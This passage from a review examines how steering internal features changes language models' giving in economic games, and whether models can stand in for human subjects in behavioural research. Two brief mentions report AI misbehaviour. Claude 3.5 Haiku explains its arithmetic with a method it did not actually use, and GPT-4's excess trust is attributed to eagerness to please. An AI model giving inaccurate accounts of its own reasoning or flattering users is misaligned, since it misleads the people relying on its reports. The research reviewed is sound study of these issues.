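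Reading a model's internal features may not reveal what causes its choices. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI model to predict which edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Giving the predictor labelled features from a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions. The three tools they tested usually detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. To establish that, researchers have to change the features and see whether the behaviour changes.

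### Features linked to giving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the dictator game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. The October 2026 version covers one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They told it to divide $100 and reply with only a number, so it wrote no reasoning. With no persona, the model gave away 46.4% on average. The average rose to 49.1% when they called it "a generous decision maker" and fell to 22.1% when they changed "generous" to "selfish".

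They then compared the model's internal states after it had read the two prompts, which differed in only that word. Each feature received a score for how well it matched the difference:

score = (h with "generous" − h with "selfish") · d

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The researchers repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which used different sums or synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that ranked high every time and always pointed the same way. They then took the top 2,048 of these, about one in 4,000 of the model's features. Most were in the middle layers.

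Zhang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether these features affect the choice. They ran the selfish prompt but replaced the features' activity with the values recorded under the generous prompt, and giving rose sharply. The opposite replacement lowered giving under the generous prompt. Nearly all of the effect came from 655 of the features, and mainly from the 328 that are relatively more active on problems with several steps, such as school mathematics. Replacing those 328 under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two personas. Replacing the other 327, which respond more to tasks like judging whether a film review is positive, lowered it by 1.0 point.

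Finally, they added the generous-minus-selfish difference in those 655 features to the model's internal state under the prompt with no persona, a technique called steering. Adding the difference moved gifts towards an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. Steering also worked in other games. As investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the difference added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

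It is less certain that these features represent altruism. In the ultimatum game, the steering that made proposers offer more also made responders demand more. A more altruistic responder should demand less, because accepting a low offer leaves more money for the other player. A preference for equal splits would explain both results. So would a tendency to answer with larger numbers, because in all of these games the supposedly generous or fair answer is the larger number.

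Zhang and colleagues checked for such a tendency with three short mathematical riddles, and steering barely changed the answers. But each riddle has one correct answer, which modest steering might not change even if the tendency exists. Asking the dictator how much to keep would be a better check, because the generous answer would then be the smaller number.

### When steering changes words and choices differently

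Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a different small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, without a sparse autoencoder. They averaged its internal states while it processed altruistic answers to moral dilemmas, and subtracted the average for non-altruistic answers. Adding a moderate amount of this difference raised the model's gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. A preference for equality can't fully explain a gift of more than half. Strong steering in the opposite direction also raised giving, so Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be two ends of one scale inside the model. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used similar steering to push models towards keeping more money in allocation games.

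The steering also changed how Qwen justified its choices. In the dictator game, Qwen used the word "utility" 1.5 times per reply when Sun and Zhang steered it away from altruism and almost never when they steered it towards altruism.

Words and choices did not always change together. Sun and Zhang built a second direction for forgiveness and tested it in trust games in which the other player had already betrayed the model. With stronger steering, the model's replies sounded more forgiving, but it sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence with small, careful transfers of around $30. A researcher who read only the explanations would have wrongly concluded that steering made the model's choices more forgiving.

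### What an intervention shows about cause

When researchers change a set of features and leave the prompt alone, any change in the gift must come from the features. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a stated rationale, but it shows only that the features can change the choice, not that they normally decide it. Similarly, finding that a drug makes people more generous wouldn't show that people who give without it do so because of a similar substance in their blood. To find out whether Llama's usual gift of 46% depends on these features, researchers would need to switch them off under the prompt with no persona and see whether giving falls. Subtracting the steering difference isn't the same as switching them off, because it pushes the model towards the state that the word "selfish" produces.

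A further limitation is that Zhang and colleagues found their features by naming the trait in the prompt, so they may have located how the model follows an instruction to be selfish. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, used the same Llama model but varied the situation as well as the persona. In some trials the dictator would meet the recipient afterwards, and in others it would not. This is the closest any of these interventions comes to manipulating reputation. Ma averaged the model's internal states in each condition, took the difference between the averages, and removed whatever overlapped with the player's age, gender and the other conditions. Adding or subtracting the part of the result that pointed towards giving could substantially change how much such factors influenced the decision. However, the model correctly worked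 out both players' final amounts in only 571 of 1,000 trials, so many of its choices may not reflect an understanding of the outcome.

Ma distinguishes showing that a concept affects a model's computations from showing that the model corresponds to people, which requires human data. Zhang and colleagues, who had no human data of their own, note that their results fit a theory in which people need self-control to override selfish impulses. Features that promote fairness words such as "split" and "equal" mostly belong to the group that is more active in multi-step reasoning, while features that promote self-interested words such as "zero" appear in both groups. But they sorted the features by the model's activity on sets of test questions, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish a human-like process. They also suggest that the model's features may have more to do with avoiding guilt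 than with enjoying generosity, because far more of them promote negative emotion words than positive ones. However, changing the emotion features in their patching experiment had little effect on giving, which counts against this explanation.

Even identical answers and identical explanations can come from different processes. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with memorised number patterns. When asked how it got the answer, the explanation it gave was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

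## Using simulated players to learn about people

A researcher who only wants to know how many people will refuse an offer may not care that a model reaches its answer in an unfamiliar way. The answer still has to be right for games people haven't played yet, and much of the dispute over using models as surrogates for people is about how anyone could know whether it will be.

### The case for simulated subjects

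John Horton proposed this for economics in a 2023 paper that called the simulated subject *homo silicus*, a play on *homo economicus*, the selfish and perfectly rational person of textbook theory. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) argue in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* that the proposal looks strongest when compared with the alternatives. Economists who simulate a market often write each player's rules by hand, and those rules stay the same when a policy changes, although people would adapt. Another common choice is to assume that players are perfect optimisers, who would accept an offer of one cent in the ultimatum game. A language model is an imperfect copy of a person, but it can respond to a new policy and shares many human biases.

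Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are cautiously optimistic about simulating people. They argue that simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some groups, try too hard to please, may reach human-looking answers by non-human means, and may fail in situations researchers have not yet studied. They think all five problems are tractable, because most studies have used only a few of the methods that could improve accuracy. Eagerness to please may explain why GPT-4 trusts more than people do in trust games, and why telling it that it needs to trust the other player affects it but not people. One remedy they suggest is to ask the model to predict, as an expert, what people would do, instead of having it play a person.

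The best evidence for simulating people is a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Anthis and colleagues report that its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in effects after adjusting for measurement error. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, put the correlation at roughly 0.85, or 72% of the variation without that adjustment. Both figures are impressive, but nobody in these experiments had to anticipate another player's move. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false positive does little harm.

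### A game the models could not recite

Gao, Burtch and colleagues chose a game that is simple but not famous in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

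Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the request shows how many steps ahead a player reasons. In equilibrium, perfect reasoners choose at random among several numbers, each of which must earn the same on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns 19 + 20p, where p is the chance that the other player asks for 20, so p must be 5%. Repeating the calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. The 108 people in the original experiment typically asked for 17.

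Between February and April 2024, Gao and colleagues had eight models play 1,000 times each: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four Llama models. The more advanced ones mostly asked for 19 or 20, except GPT-3.5, whose requests varied more than people's. No model's requests were distributed like people's. Changing the rules did not bring the models closer to people. In one variant, where a request for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11, people chose 19 more often, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played exactly as before. A second variant hardly affected people but markedly changed how GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet played.

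The usual methods for making models play more like people mostly failed too. Gao and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning, four languages, and personas based on 143 Americans who had played the game for their study. When the prompt included sample answers, the models mainly copied those answers. GPT-4o did match the human distribution after further training on the original players' choices and reasons, but the test compared it with those same choices.

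Claude 3 Opus explained its request for a large number as fairness, because it would let the other player gain more. Both Claude models sometimes mistakenly described the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel *more*.

Gao and colleagues suspect that models had looked more human in famous games because they remembered those games. The models could reproduce the instructions of a well-known number-guessing game, which tests the same kind of reasoning, 75% to 100% of the time, but could almost never reproduce those of the shekel game. This evidence is limited, since it covers only two games and a model may have read about a game without being able to recite its instructions. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but a good match with human play in a famous game is still weak evidence of a match in an obscure one.

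Benjamin Manning and John Horton studied the same game in *General Social Agents* (2025). They considered only prompts that an economic theory suggested, selected the mixture of prompts that best reproduced human requests in the original game, and checked it on variants. They used this mixture to predict how new people would play new games, with ranges of 1 to 10 and 1 to 7. Its prediction error was 53% to 73% smaller than that of the same kind of model without extra instructions.

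This is a much better test than most, because Manning and Horton chose the prompts before the games were created or the players recruited. But the new games closely resemble the old one, and an error that started high can still be sizeable after a large reduction. The method is also more limited than a general substitute for human players. By Manning and Horton's reasoning, prompts tuned on a $20 dictator game and checked on a $5 one may help to predict behavior in a $50 one, but would be of little use for predicting punishment or the effects of reputation.

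### Same average, different outcome

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that researchers should limit what they claim from simulated groups. They worry mainly that models behave like an "average persona", making roughly the right typical choice but varying too little around it.

An invented example, using the kind of threshold model that Mark Granovetter published in 1978, shows why that matters. Ten colleagues are collecting for a charity, and each gives once enough others have given. The first needs no other donors, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first person gives, which persuades the second, and eventually all ten have given. The average person in this group needs 4.5 other donors. If all ten were copies of that average person, nobody would give, because each would be waiting for others to give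 first.

Some questions don't need such variety. Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if everybody has the same mild preference about their neighbours. But Wu and colleagues point out that when all players are alike, researchers can often work out the result mathematically, in which case it is unclear what a simulation adds.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half measured variety, and most of those found less variety than there is among people. The reviewers recommend reporting the spread beside the average and, where the spread is too small, claiming only broad group-level patterns. This is sensible but not quite strict enough, since a simulated group can match the spread of people's choices without following the decision rules people use.

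### Models built to choose

Researchers can also change the model instead of the prompt. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B further on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments and published the result, Centaur, in *Nature* in 2025. They tested it on people and whole experiments they had left out of the training. Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models did. Binz and colleagues wrote that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

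That claim is too broad. When Gao and colleagues had Centaur play the shekel game, its requests were varied but still unlike people's. Hullman and colleagues object more generally that success on a sample of experiments gives no statistical guarantee of success on the next one. Experiments left out of Centaur's further training may also still have been in the text on which Meta had already trained Llama. And the method needs a lot of human data, while surrogates are most attractive where such data are scarce.

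Decision models, which spread quickly in autumn 2026, look promising for a different reason. A decision model reads a question with a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option in one step, without writing any text. Saxena and colleagues compared ten of them with eight language models in November 2026, but left training the decision models on human choices to future work.

For the games, Saxena and colleagues used the same human data from MobLab as Mei and colleagues. They took seven roles from five games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, and sorted the answers into ten equal ranges. The four decision models that lead general benchmarks (Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity) came closer to the human distribution than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons, but the language models were better at picking the most common human answer.

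Some of the decision models' advantage in matching the spread of people's choices may come from uncertainty rather than any likeness to people. An unsure model distributes its probability over many options, which brings it closer to a varied population whatever the reason for its uncertainty. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform distribution, which gives every range the same probability, does well on this measure. The answer format may also have made the decision models do worse on the most common answer. In one version the options were 5, 15, 25 and so on, so a dictator could not choose exactly half.

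Their experiment on jobs is harder to dismiss. Applicants to a call centre had chosen between an ordinary office job and one with another arrangement, such as working from home, at varying rates of pay. As the pay gap changed, the share of applicants choosing each job shifted gradually. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual shift, whereas language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. A model that divided its choices between the jobs but ignored pay would have produced the same split at every pay gap. Neither kind of model reproduced the 25% to 30% of applicants who seem to have been inattentive when choosing.

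### Two tests against experimental results

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues (not the team that ran the punishment experiments) rebuilt twelve published experiments and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose findings that later human studies had supported, including one about the trust game and another that people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

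Their first score is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. In the simplest case it is

agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m),

where h is the probability, given the human data, that the effect exists, and m is the same for the model. If h is 0.95 and m is 0.10, agreement is 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14.

Scores were often near the extremes, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Even when the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Doing well in one field didn't mean doing well in another. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to act as a human participant, scored 0.62 in social psychology and 0.26 in strategic games. Telling models to act as human participants didn't improve agreement on average.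 Adding demographic details helped a little, and adding life stories didn't help any further.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used a survey task rather than a game. They had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some with a label showing an AI's verdict and some without. GPT-5.2, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B then answered in each person's place. People rated headlines from their own political side half a point higher than headlines from the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and almost zero for Llama. All three models changed their ratings when they saw the labels, as people did. But the labels explained 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in Llama's, so anyone using Llama to decide whether such labels are worth having would have greatly overestimated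 their effect.

How much a good result proves depends on whether the model, or the researchers who adjusted it, could have met the data before.

| Test | Unseen people? | Unseen games or tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Manning and Horton's new number games | Yes | Yes, but closely related to the old game |
| Centaur, left-out participants | Yes | No |
| Centaur, left-out experiments | Yes | Left out of the further training, perhaps not of Llama's |
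| Gao and colleagues' shekel game | No, published in 2012 | No, but the models could not recite it |
| Decision models | No | No |
| The twelve rebuilt experiments | No | No |
| Headline ratings | Not established | Not a game, and no training on the task |

The twelve rebuilt experiments should have favoured the models because most of the findings are famous, so failures on them are more informative than successes. Tests on new scenarios remain rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on such scenarios.

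### Correcting the simulation with real people

All of these tests ask whether a model is accurate enough to replace people. Hullman and colleagues prefer to assume that it isn't, and to measure the error. A researcher recruits some people, simulates a counterpart for each, and simulates many more players from the same population. The corrected average is

corrected = H − λ(S₁ − S₂),

where H is the average among the people, S₁ is the average among their simulated counterparts, and S₂ is the average in the large simulated group. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the simulation gets.

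Suppose 10,000 simulated proposers offer 50% on average. The researcher also has 200 real proposers, who offer 43% on average, 8 points less than the 51% their simulated counterparts offer. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 43 − (51 − 50) = 42%, which is the simulated 50% less the 8-point error. The correction subtracts 1 point from the real proposers' 43% because their counterparts offer 1 point more than the full simulated group, which suggests that these 200 people are probably slightly more generous than the population average.

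The simulation can make the estimate more precise as well. Suppose people's offers have a standard deviation of 18 points, but the differences between people and their counterparts have one of only 15. The standard error falls from 18/√200 = 1.27 points to about 15/√200 = 1.06. Without simulation, the researcher would have needed

200 × (18/15)² = 288

people for the same precision. (This ignores the small uncertainty in the average of the 10,000.)

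The gain depends on how well the model predicts who will offer more and who will offer less. If every simulated player offered 50%, both simulated averages would be 50% and would cancel, so the estimate would be no more precise than one from the 200 people alone. With the best λ and a very large simulation, the effective number of people is the actual number multiplied by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between people's offers and those of their simulated counterparts. For 200 people to be as informative as 288, r must be about 0.55.

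Gains in practice have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The effective sample size rose by at most about 13%, to 11,275, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions. Another team increased the effective sample size by up to 14% in social surveys. Even a perfect model of people would have limited gains, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

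The correction also requires that the people and the simulated players represent the same population and that the model was not trained on this sample. The 8 points apply only to one game with one set of instructions, so a researcher cannot use them to estimate the error in the dictator game. Hullman and colleagues add that a researcher who has recruited enough people to measure the error well may not need the simulation.

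### People treat models differently

Even a perfect simulation of people playing one another could mislead a company that wants to know how customers will treat its bargaining software. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge how appropriate moves were when made by a person or by a language model acting for a person. They paid a bonus for guessing the most common judgment, so that participants would report the shared norm, not just their own taste. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

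For a £10 dictator game, people considered an even split the most appropriate, whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when a model made them, including the even split, which they rated about 0.2 lower.

In the ultimatum game, participants found it about as appropriate for a model to refuse a person's offer as for a person to do so. According to the abstract, refusing became more appropriate when a model made the offer, but this was reliably true only of offers above half, perhaps because people take a very generous offer from a model for a mistake. There was no clear difference for low offers, where fairness is at stake. Niszczota and Antoniou cite earlier experiments in which people demanded more from a model than from a person, but the norms they measured don't seem to explain that.

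In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) measured choices rather than judgments. They had 1,152 people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after exchanging messages with their partner. The researchers gave the model one of three personas. The cooperative persona was meant to help its partner, the selfish one to consider only its own payoff, and the fair one to consider both players but put itself slightly first.

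When people knew they were playing a machine, they cooperated with the fair model about as much as with other people. They cooperated less with the cooperative model, although it almost always cooperated, and least with the selfish one. Almost every model promised to cooperate, and people and the fair model agreed to cooperate in 87.5% of their games. People broke such agreements more often with all three models than with other people.

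Wang and colleagues note that the fair model occasionally broke its promises, and that people cooperated more with it than with the model that never broke any. This doesn't show that a few broken promises increase cooperation, because the study had only three personas, which differed in much more than honesty. But the results are a good reason not to predict how people will treat a model from how they treat each other. To find out how people will treat a model, researchers need to have it play real people, who should know as much about their partner as they would in ordinary use.

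### Five uses and the evidence they need

Generating hypotheses is the least demanding use of simulated players, because researchers can then test the hypotheses on people. The simulation still has to pick out true hypotheses more often than chance would. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a researcher simulates 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, then at those rates the simulation supports about 8 of the true ones and 75 of the false ones. Only about one in ten of the supported hypotheses is true, the same proportion as before the simulation. These are the highest rates that any model produced, so a typical model may do better. Judging whether simulation helps requires a record of which hypotheses it supported and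 how they fared in experiments with people, and laboratories would have to publish their failures to provide it.

Piloting an experiment on a model may reveal an ambiguous instruction or an answer format that doesn't work. To rely on such a pilot, a researcher needs to know that it reveals the same problems as a human one. Some models misread the shekel game, which people manage easily, so instructions that confuse a model may be clear to people. Using models to decide how many participants to recruit is riskier. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if the simulated effect is twice the real one, the experiment needs four times as many people as planned.

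To predict people's average answer to a question with a model, researchers need human answers to the same question from the same population. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes that researchers use a model's estimates only after adjusting them to human data and showing that the remaining gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Passing this test does not show whether the model can imitate individuals.

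The model should also beat a simpler method. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

If a naive guess is off by 20 points, an economic theory by 11 and the best possible prediction by 10, the theory's completeness is 9/10 because it achieves nine of the ten possible points of improvement over the naive guess. A language model using the same information could improve on the theory by one point at most. Economic models already come close to the best possible prediction of average cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to work that Liang reviews, so a language model has little to add there.

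A model can correctly estimate a treatment effect, meaning how much a change in the game changes behaviour, only if its error is the same in both versions of the game. A model that offers 48% in the ultimatum game is only 8 points above the pooled human average of 40%. But if it also gives 48% in the dictator game, where people give 28%, it shows no difference between the games, while people show a difference of 12 points. A model that is 15 points too generous in both games would get the difference exactly right. A researcher therefore needs human data from both versions, or a good record of the model predicting similar effects before they were published.

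Explaining people's motives is the hardest use of simulated players, and better prediction doesn't necessarily make it easier. Liang points out that an explanation is valuable partly because it shows what would happen if somebody intervened. A simulated player could predict every ultimatum offer correctly without showing whether people feared rejection or wanted to be fair. Its stated reasons can't settle this, but they can suggest a theory to test. Binz and colleagues, for example, turned a language model's explanation of a strategy into an explicit cognitive model and checked how well that model predicted people's choices.
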